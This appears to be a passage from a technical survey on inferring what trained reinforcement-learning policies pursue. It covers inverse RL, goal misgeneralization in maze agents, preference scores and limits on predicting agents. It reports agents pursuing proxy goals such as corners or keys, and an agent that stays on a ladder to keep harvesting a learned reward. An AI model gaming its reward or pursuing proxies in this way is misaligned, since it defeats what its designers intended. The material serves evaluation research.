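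The same approach helps when the environment contains another agent, such as a second mouse that competes for the cheese. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies two players, one of whom commits to a strategy before the other responds. The paper proves that watching the second player respond to a single fixed strategy can reveal too little about that player's reward, even with unlimited data. For example, a ranger who always patrols the same route may never learn how poachers would respond to a different one. By varying the first player's strategy, the learner can recover enough of the second player's reward to plan against that player. An evaluator could do this with two mice by controlling how the rival moves.

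### The agent has to be competent in every environment

Amin and Singh's theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment the experimenter builds. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone cannot establish such an assumption. The experimenter can at least give a person or an animal time to learn how a new environment works, but extra time does not help an agent whose policy is frozen.

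If the two-stage search were applied to a frozen mouse that always chooses "right", the first stage would find every pair of states tied. When "right" means "stay", the mouse stays in s, which implies that s is worth at least as much as its partner, but it also stays in the partner, which implies the reverse. The states would also be tied if "right" meant "move". If the experimenter continued to the second stage anyway, a mouse that always stayed would seem to value every remaining state as highly as the best one, and a mouse that always gambled would seem to value them all as little as the worst. The recovered reward would depend entirely on how the experimenter had assigned the actions.

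A constant reward fits any behavior, so contradictory choices leave the learner with only constant rewards, not an empty set. An evaluator who gets this result should first suspect that the agent didn't understand the environments, before concluding that it wants nothing.

Moving walls is a much safer change. A policy that trained on thousands of mazes can see a new wall and has probably learned to go around it. Langosco and colleagues' maze policy reached the upper right corner in new layouts, so its behavior there was roughly optimal for the goal "go to the corner". IRL across many layouts, with the cheese in different places, should recover that goal.

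IRL would do badly with Blüml and colleagues' Pong agents, which probably lost to a motionless opponent because they had relied on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. A method that assumed optimal play would look for a reward under which losing by 15 points was optimal, and would attribute the loss to a preference for losing rather than to the missing cue. The evaluator therefore has to test an agent's skills before trusting a recovered reward.

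Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This added error is small for a policy that makes small mistakes, but the evaluator can't calculate the shortfall without knowing the agent's goal.

### When the model of behavior is wrong

Every IRL method needs a behavioral model, a rule for how an agent with a given reward would act. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in this rule a method can tolerate. They assume unlimited data, so any mistake in the recovered reward comes from the model. They accept a recovered reward if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

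| Assumed behavior | Errors it tolerates: same optimal policies | Errors it tolerates: same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None (fails even when the model is right) |
| Boltzmann-rational: the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value | Any pattern of mistakes, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong guess about how random the agent is |
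| Maximum causal entropy: the agent seeks both reward and randomness | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong guess about the weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model is therefore a better choice than strict optimality for a clumsy policy. If a mouse goes the right way 80% of the time in every state, the model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the mouse's mistakes follow a pattern the model does not predict. This is no longer guaranteed if the mouse usually goes the wrong way in some states.

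Under any of the three models, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong reward function. Suppose a mouse passes up a large piece of cheese four steps away for a small piece one step away. An evaluator who assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9 concludes that the small piece is worth at least 0.9³, or 73%, as much as the large one. If γ is actually 0.7, the small piece could be worth as little as 34% as much. This result surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. An evaluator of a trained policy has an advantage, because the designers' code contains the discount factor used in training.

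The models also depend on a correct transition function, which describes where each action leads. Even an evaluator who knows the environment perfectly can use the wrong one if the policy is frozen. Suppose a mouse trained on an ordinary floor keeps choosing right on ice that looks the same but carries it left. An evaluator who assumes the mouse knows how the ice behaves will infer that it wants to go left. Modeling the mouse with the ordinary floor's transition function gives the right inference, because its choices still reflect that floor. To avoid the mistake, the evaluator has to know which changes to the environment the policy could detect.

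These results are strict because they require exactly the same optimal policies or ranking. Skalse and Abate expect that a small error in the discount factor or transition function will cause only a small error in the recovered reward, but they leave that question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) addresses it by analyzing how far the recovered reward can be from the true one.

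### IRL and goal evaluation compared

IRL and goal evaluation both infer an agent's goal from its behavior. They differ in what the inferred goal is used for, and most of their other differences follow from that.

| | Standard IRL | Evaluating a trained policy's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a new agent to do what an expert does, or learn what the expert prefers | Find out whether the policy pursues the intended goal or a proxy |
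| Source of data | Demonstrations, often by a person and often expensive | Runs of a frozen policy, usually cheap to repeat in a simulator |
| Control over the environment | Usually none | The evaluator chooses or builds each environment |
| Competence | Assumes that the expert acts optimally, or makes mistakes of a known kind | Treats competence as a separate question and tests it in each new environment |
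| Output | One reward function, selected from a set that fits the data equally well | A comparison of candidate goals, with the environments where each one's predictions fail |

Skalse and Abate point out that when the purpose is imitation, it isn't fundamentally important whether the recovered reward matches what the expert wanted. Suppose someone applied standard IRL to recordings of the CoinRun policy in its training levels. Both "get the coin" and "go right" would fit the recordings, and either could train a new agent to finish those levels. That would be enough for imitation, but an evaluator still wouldn't know which of the two goals the policy pursues.

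IRL researchers choose environments carefully because an expert's time is expensive. An evaluator can often run a frozen policy a million times, and chooses environments for a different reason, which is to bring the intended goal into conflict with the proxy.

The two fields merge when the expert is a trained policy and the learner picks the environments. An evaluator could apply Amin and Singh's greedy method or Kleine Buening and colleagues' regret rule to a frozen maze policy, using only changes that the policy can observe and has the skill to handle. With maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), MacDermott and colleagues searched for the utility function that best predicts a policy, which is already close to maximum entropy IRL. Before treating the recovered reward as evidence about the policy's goal, the evaluator would still have to check its predictions in mazes that were not used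 to recover it.

Even the merged method has practical limits. Villin and colleagues tested theirs only in environments small enough for exact computation. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' version for larger environments, the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. As with MEG, the learner can find only rewards that its description of the environment can express.

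Fitting a single reward to all the environments can also hide a pattern. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in small mazes and to the corner in large ones. A method that fits one weight for cheese and one for the corner may return two similar weights, which would predict about the same preference in mazes of every size. An evaluator who keeps each maze's results separate would see where the mouse's behavior changes.

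## Policies that pursue several goals

If a mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, the question of whether it pursues the intended goal or a proxy has no good answer. Either answer would predict its behavior well in some mazes and badly in the rest. It is more useful to ask which goal the policy pursues under which conditions or, if it might pursue many things, how it ranks them.

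### A mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese placed at random in the top right 5-by-5 region of each maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the top right corner, and in a few mazes reached neither.

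Often the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the policy doesn't have to choose. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They ran the policy once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which it faced this choice and the cheese was outside the training region. The policy got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have the same accuracy.

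They then tried to predict the outcome from the maze alone, using logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. They fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and tested them on the rest. Six of the 11 features they tried beat the constant guess, but many features were strongly correlated. Only three had a stable effect when they repeated the analysis on different splits of the data.

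| Feature of the maze | Accuracy using only this feature | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Together, the three features predicted the policy's choice with 82.4% accuracy, about two-fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The policy was less likely to get the cheese as each distance grew. If it had chosen between cheese and corner at random, the maze would not have helped to predict its choice, so this improvement is good evidence that its goal depends on the circumstances.

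### Why visual distance matters

A policy can switch between two targets without any change in what it values. Suppose a mouse values the cheese and the corner at 1 each and discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the cheese is 5 steps away and the corner is 10, the cheese is worth 0.59 and the corner 0.35, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the distances are reversed, it goes to the corner.

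For such a mouse, only the number of steps matters, so two mazes with the same step counts should lead to the same choice, however near the cheese looks. Cheese just behind a wall, for example, may be very close in the image and still take 20 steps to reach. But in Mini and colleagues' regression, straight-line distance helped predict the choice even when the step count was included. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

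Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, writes in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* that nearly all decision squares in training lay inside the region where cheese could appear, so moving toward the cheese earned reward mostly when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. The network may therefore have learned to pursue cheese more strongly the more a maze resembles those situations.

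The evidence for an effect of visual distance is weak, however. Straight-line distance and step count are highly correlated (0.886), and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance from mouse to cheese did not reduce accuracy. In all 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, more steps to the cheese made the mouse less likely to reach it, but straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and a slight opposite effect in a fourth. The evidence for step count is stronger because the mouse also became less likely to head for the cheese when the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing any straight-line distance.

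A single, more complicated goal might also explain the results. Grietzer suggests that the mouse might gain a little value at every step from being near the corner, gain more from sharing a square with the cheese, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Grietzer doubts that this would predict the details well, but hasn't ruled it out. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* supports another explanation, in which the network has one signal for the direction of the cheese, and that signal often points to the corner in unfamiliar mazes. Under all these explanations, predicting the mouse's behavior requires knowing where the cheese is.

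### Turning choices into scores

An evaluator can describe a choice between two targets with a rate and the conditions under which it holds. With dozens of objects, it helps to give each one a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the policy will choose one over the other. The Elo system, devised for rating chess players, does this with the formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

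where V_A and V_B are the scores. Equivalently, the difference in scores is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Suppose a mouse makes 100 choices between each pair of three objects.

| Pair | Choice rate | Odds | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese over lamp | 80% | 4 to 1 | 241 |
| Lamp over ball | 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| Cheese over ball | 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the evaluator can set the ball's score to 0. The first two rows then give scores of 191 for the lamp and 432 for the cheese. The difference of 432 between the cheese and the ball means odds of 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, so the mouse should choose the cheese over the ball 92% of the time. The observed rate in the third row is 90%, which is well within the error expected from 100 choices, so the three rates are consistent.

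If the mouse had chosen cheese over the ball only 60% of the time, the objects would rank in the same order, but no set of scores would fit all three rates. At 30%, its preferences would be circular, so the objects could not even be ranked.

Sometimes the mouse reaches neither object. Suppose that in 100 mazes it reaches the cheese first 60 times, the lamp first 15 times, and neither 25 times. The evaluator can treat "neither" as a third competitor with a score of 0. The cheese then gets 400 × log₁₀(60/25) = 152, and the lamp gets 400 × log₁₀(15/25) = −89. The difference is still 241, but the lamp's score is negative because the mouse reaches neither object more often than it reaches the lamp first. This could mean that the mouse doesn't care about lamps or that it gets stuck.

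Accidental contact can distort the scores. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an invisible object in small mazes with the object their agent was seeking. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. In such mazes, a mouse that always preferred cheese to the lamp, and the lamp to the ball, would score 80% on every pair. The formula would predict 94% for cheese over the ball, so accidental contact would make the mouse's preferences look inconsistent.

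### Rankings from 298 agents

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used these scores to study how training shapes an agent's preferences. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, which they observed as images. In each stage of training, the goal was an object of one color (black, red or blue) and one shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step brought a penalty of 0.1.

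The researchers trained twelve agents on a single goal each. They then gave copies of each agent a second stage of training with one of eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. They trained further agents in mazes containing a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new color, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

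The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young fitted Elo scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted choice rates were off by about 9 points on average. One list of scores therefore summarizes most, but not all, of an agent's choices.

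The scores showed several patterns:

- **Shape usually had a stronger pull than color.** An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, since an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. Black had the weakest pull of all, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.
- **Earlier goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross.
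- **A shared feature crowded out new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- **Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature.** Crosses often had a much lower score if they appeared in the second goal rather than the first. Without a shared feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

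The second pattern can mislead anyone who evaluates a retrained policy. If designers find that a mouse pursues a proxy and retrain it on the intended goal, it may do well in the new training environments and still value the proxy.

The influence of shape seems to conflict with the earlier maze result, in which an agent trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking that agent's images had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

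Their explanation is that the network receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and which one it used was arbitrary. "Likes yellow" and "likes lines" may therefore both be poor descriptions of an agent that seeks whatever stands out in the green channel. Colour channels alone do not explain every agent's behaviour. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests it had also learned something about shape.

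### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ is a list of ten 0s and 1s that marks the object's color and shape. The matrix S determines how quickly value attaches to each feature, and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. The predicted probability that the agent reaches an object when it is the only one in the maze is σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

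The simulation adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = σ(v) + τ h(σ(v)),

where v is the value of the training goal. The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards randomness, since the entropy h is highest when the probability is one half, and it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without distractors, the two terms balance when v = 1/τ. For a second stage of training, the simulation continues from the values of w that the first stage produced.

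To see how this produces the patterns above, suppose the target value 1/τ is 1.2, all values start at 0, and training on one feature does not affect the others. Suppose also that crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
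| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond gives 0.6 to red and 0.6 to diamond. A red cross is then worth 0.6 because it is red, so the second stage adds only another 0.6, with 0.4 going to cross and 0.2 to red. The second stage does not reduce the value of diamond. Reversing the order leaves cross with twice as much value.

The full model has 57 fitted parameters, which all the agents share. Brown and Young measured its error as the KL divergence between predicted and observed choice rates, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. They compared the full model with a version that ignored the order of the stages and one that considered only the last stage.

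| Agents used to fit the model → agents predicted | Latent policy gradients | Ignoring order | Last stage only | Equal chance for every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents → the same agents | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| One stage → two stages | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| No distractors → distractors | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The model cut the error roughly in half even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. Ignoring order made little difference overall, so order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092, so measuring an agent's preferences is still clearly better than predicting them from its training.

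The model fitted to all the agents picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs. This share fell to 79.03% when the researchers recalculated the rates without runs that reached neither object, presumably because the comparison then included more pairs in which the agent seldom reached anything.

All of this evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it could not represent an agent that liked red crosses but neither red nor crosses in general. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history. They argue that training on many similar histories partly makes up for this, which is reasonable for the averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that any single agent's ranking may depend a lot on its random seed.

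### Means and ends

A high score shows that a policy chooses an object, but the object may only be a means to another goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

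A policy's choices are ambiguous in the same way. If a key opens the only door to the cheese, a mouse will fetch the key whether it wants cheese or keys. Better scoring cannot resolve this, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such cases the means always scores at least as well as the end. The evaluator has to make the key useless, for example by removing the door, while leaving the key in view and the cheese within reach. A mouse that wanted the key only to open the door should then ignore it.

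Langosco and colleagues' agent failed this kind of test by collecting more keys than it had chests to open, and Arghal and colleagues' language model sometimes picked up a key that had no door. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a more extreme case. The agent played a game in which it had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers then put the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first about 93% of the time.

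The agent could reach a gem directly, because some levels of the game had no keys or locks and it had mastered those too. So it did not fetch the blue key for lack of that skill. It may still not have noticed that the locks were missing, or not have learned that a key without a lock is useless, since keys had always come with locks in training. In that case the key would be a proxy cue for what to do next rather than something the agent valued for its own sake. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could first train the agent on levels where some keys have no lock, then test it in new layouts. That would be a test of the retrained agent, however. If further training is not an option, the evaluator can move the useless key farther away and measure how long a detour the agent will make for it. (The result also comes from one environment and mostly from one saved version of the network.)

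Valuing a means for its own sake, even slightly, can have severe effects. Marklund and colleagues show this in an example with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental state only with a small probability ε. In the instrumental state, the reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

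With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.1 per step. Suppose someone trains the agent with a reward of 2 for the instrumental state instead of −1. Moving on would earn (20 + 2)/17, or about 1.3 per step, while staying in the instrumental state would earn 2, so the agent stays there forever. Under the original reward, this earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

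In a theorem by Marklund and colleagues, the training reward mixes the true reward with the value of each state, which is the future reward it leads to. However small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy for this training reward gets the worst possible average true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. They attribute this to two properties of the environment. The agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often, and it can easily return to a state that leads to them but gives little reward itself.

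They see the same pattern in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. One agent, trained on a reward learned from human feedback, stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It needed the key to complete the level, but completing the level would have ended the game, while the agent kept receiving the learned reward as long as it stayed on the ladder.

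These are cases of misspecification, because the training reward itself treats a means as an end. But the two properties also suggest a test for a policy trained on a correct reward. An evaluator could build a maze in which the mouse can pick up keys again and again, but getting the cheese ends the episode. If the mouse keeps collecting keys and never goes to the cheese, it probably values keys for their own sake. If it goes to the cheese, that is weaker evidence that it doesn't value keys this way, because the theorem applies to policies optimized for the test environment, and a frozen policy may never have learned to exploit an endless supply of keys.

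### Reporting a table instead of a goal

For a policy like this, an evaluator should report a table of preferences, along with the conditions under which each one holds. For an imaginary maze policy, part of it might look like this:

| Choice | Conditions | Result in 100 mazes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or corner | Cheese 5 steps from the decision square | Cheese 88, corner 10, neither 2 | Reaches the corner in 97 of 100 mazes without cheese |
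| Cheese or corner | Cheese 20 steps from the decision square | Cheese 41, corner 52, neither 7 | Reaches cheese 20 steps away in 95 of 100 mazes where it lies on the way to the corner |
| Cheese or key | No door, both 10 steps away | Key first 70, cheese first 28, neither 2 | Steps on an invisible object first in 12 of 100 mazes |

The conditions matter because an overall rate depends on the mix of tests. Mini and colleagues' policy got the cheese in 71.4% of their mazes, but the rate would have been lower if the cheese had been far from the corner in more of them. Brown and Young placed objects at random, so their scores also average over near and far objects, and we cannot tell from them whether an agent's ranking changes with distance. An evaluator who reports scores should therefore also list the pairs that the scores predict badly.

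If the designers retrain the policy, even with the same code, the evaluator has to measure the table again. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one of the highly capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

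## Predicting behavior in environments that were not tested

A table of preferences describes what a policy did in the environments an evaluator tested, but the policy's designers will usually use it in others. Whether the results apply there depends on how the new environments differ from the tested ones and on what the policy has learned about how its surroundings work.

### What a clean record shows

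Suppose an evaluator runs a mouse in 300 randomly generated mazes, and it goes to the cheese every time. If the mouse fails to reach the cheese in a fraction p of such mazes, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of mazes, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

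Like a MEG score, this limit applies only to the mix of environments used to calculate it. Suppose 1 maze in 1,000 has the cheese in a dead end, and the mouse always ignores cheese in dead ends. The probability that the 300 tests include no such maze is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If a fifth of the mazes after deployment have the cheese in a dead end, the mouse will fail in that fifth.

An evaluator who knows roughly how the mix will change can adjust the limit. If no kind of maze becomes more than k times as common, the rate of deviation can't grow by more than a factor of k. With k = 5, the limit rises from 1% to 5%. In the dead-end example k is 200, which makes the limit useless. The evaluator can avoid this problem by sampling each important kind of maze separately, with 300 runs for each. This is especially useful when a policy's goal depends on the circumstances, but it covers only the kinds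 of maze that someone thought to list.

### Predicting an agent from its world model

Further predictions require an assumption about how the policy chooses. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that the agent has a world model, a description of what causes what in its surroundings, and that it makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. In the spirit of Dennett, they don't require the agent to contain an explicit model, only to behave as if it had one.

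The evaluator can't see the model. What the evaluator does know is the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1, and how often each outcome follows each decision d in the training environment. (The agent must have tried every decision at least occasionally, as many policies do while they are still learning.)

Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there. This is a strong assumption about the agent's competence. Even so, two world models that make the same predictions about everything that happens in training can make different predictions about what would happen if someone intervened.

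After such an intervention, the evaluator can rule out a decision if some alternative is better in every world model that fits the data. The agent is weakly predictable if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out all but one.

The main theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Suppose the intervention sets some variables to the values z, and the agent observes the context c before it decides. Let P_d be the probabilities in the training environment when the agent makes decision d, and E_d the corresponding averages. For each decision, define

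N(d) = P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z),

L(d) = E_d[Y | c, z] × P_d(c, z) / N(d),

H(d) = (E_d[Y | c, z] × P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)) / N(d).

L(d) is the lowest utility that any world model consistent with the data can assign to decision d after the intervention, and H(d) is the highest. A grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if L(d) > H(d′) for some pair of decisions d and d′. The evaluator can then rule out d′, because even its best case is worse than the worst case for d.

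The term 1 − P_d(z) is the share of training cases in which the variables did not already have the values z. The data do not show how those cases would turn out under the intervention, so a world model can fill them in with any utility from 0 to 1. The condition becomes simple if there is no context, Y is either 0 or 1, and the decision has no effect on the variables that the evaluator changes:

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d′(z, Y = 0) > 1.

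Neither term can be larger than P(z), so the condition can hold only if the variables already had the values z in more than half of the training cases. If an intervention sets the variables to values that were rare in training, then no decision can be ruled out.

### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart by observation. The system might be used for patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Two world models fit all the training data but make different predictions for these patients.

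| Patient type | Usual Z | Treatments that work normally | With Z fixed at 1, model 1 | With Z fixed at 1, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| Share who recover | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

An agent with model 1 gives the new patients treatment B, and an agent with model 2 gives them treatment A. The training data don't rule out model 2, even though they seem to favor B, which works for more patients overall and for everyone whose Z is already 1.

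The bounds follow from the table. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. B works for all of them and A for half, so they add 0.4 to B's recovery rate and 0.2 to A's. The evaluator has no data on how the other 60% respond once their Z is 1. In the worst case for B, they all recover with A and none with B, so B's advantage over A is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for A, its advantage over B is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The evaluator could rule out a treatment only if one of these worst-case figures were above zero.

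The evaluator in this example knows exactly what the agent wants, but that is not enough to predict its choice. The same could happen with a mouse that is known to want cheese but can't see it from the start. If a lamp was always lit at the cheese's end in training, the mouse may expect lamps to light up where there is cheese, or cheese to appear where a lamp is lit. When it sees the evaluator switch on a lamp at the other end, only the second expectation gives it a reason to go there. A mouse that goes there is using a proxy cue, which here means it has the right goal but the wrong world model.

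### Which experiment would settle it

To settle the medical case, someone would have to fix Z at 1 for a group of patients and let the agent learn how they respond to both treatments. If 80% recovered with B and 20% with A, a grounded agent could no longer hold model 2, and the evaluator could predict that it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents grounded in several environments. If the planned change affects several variables, experiments on only some of them can still narrow the bounds.

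The agent has to learn the results too. An evaluator who ran the trial in private would learn what the drug does, but not what the agent expects it to do. The evaluator could instead present the agent with a patient on the drug and see which treatment it picks. That would show what the agent picks in this case, but much less about how it would respond to a different drug.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

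Bellot and colleagues work out what happens without the convenient assumptions of exact grounding and a known utility. The table shows the worst-case advantages in the medical example under different assumptions.

| Assumption | B over A, at least | A over B, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, Z fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
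| The agent pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of cases where the patient recovers | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The same, but the link between that measure and recovery is unknown | −1 | −1 |
| Z is 1 for 90% of new patients instead of 40%, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The agent learns that something about Z has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 means that the data give no information about the choice. The third and fourth rows describe an agent with a proxy goal. If the proxy and the true outcome were closely enough related in training, the evaluator can still infer something about the agent's choice without knowing how they are related after the change. But the bounds are wider than for an agent with a known goal, and in this example they are too wide to rule out either treatment.

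An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably rejects a decision only when an alternative is better by more than some margin λ, the worst-case advantage has to exceed λ instead of zero.

Knowing the causal structure can make behavior in an untested environment predictable. The medical case is ambiguous because the patient's hidden type affects both blood pressure and recovery. If the evaluator knew that the agent's model had no such hidden common cause, the results for patients whose Z was already 1 would apply to everyone. B works for all of those patients and A for half of them, so the evaluator could predict that the agent would choose B. An evaluator of a maze policy may have this advantage, because the code that generates the levels often places the cheese at random. Then nothing else in the level explains where the cheese is, although the policy may not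 have learned this.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an agent's behavior can show if it considers its own decisions fair or harmful. By their definition, an agent considers a decision fair if it expects the same utility for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. Suppose 60% of one group recover. The agent could believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of the same people would have recovered as members of the other group, and observing its behavior can't narrow this range. Its behavior therefore can't show that it considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them even roughly fair.

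Perceived harm is easier to bound. By their definition, a decision harms a patient if the patient would have been better off under a default decision. If the default treatment A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, the share of patients the agent believes it would harm by choosing B must be between 0% and 40%.

All these bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, even contrived ones. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation, since an evaluator who considers simpler models more likely could make a useful prediction where the theorem allows none. The theory also assumes unlimited data, an environment without feedback loops, and an agent that knows about the change, though a frozen policy may be unable to detect it.

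### What success under many changes implies

If an evaluator knew that an agent's world model was accurate, they could use their own knowledge of the environment to predict what the agent would do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* shows that choosing optimally under certain interventions guarantees an accurate model. Local interventions change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with a stated probability. If an agent chooses optimally under all such mixtures, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. The theorem holds for all decision problems except a negligible set of finely tuned ones.

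The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the medical example, an evaluator could tell the agent that a patient has taken the blood-pressure drug with probability q, and otherwise has a condition that A always cures and B never does. Suppose the agent picks A when q is low and B when it is high, and switches at q = 0.625. The two treatments must seem equally good to it there, so

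0.625 × (advantage of B with the drug) = 0.375 × 1.

The advantage of B is then 0.6, which matches model 1. An agent with model 2 would pick A at every value of q. The switch point therefore shows which treatment the agent prefers and how much better it expects B to be with the drug.

Even a small model requires many such tests. With two binary variables, the method needs four switch points, one for each value of each variable. With n binary variables, testing each variable under every setting of the others would take n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ switch points, or 5,120 for ten variables. Locating each switch point to within 0.01 takes about seven choices, as in Amin and Singh's search.

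The method can tolerate an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible utility, but errors in the recovered model grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. In 1,000 random simulated environments with two variables, the method found the correct direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the shortfall could be as large as 30% of the difference in utility between the two decisions.

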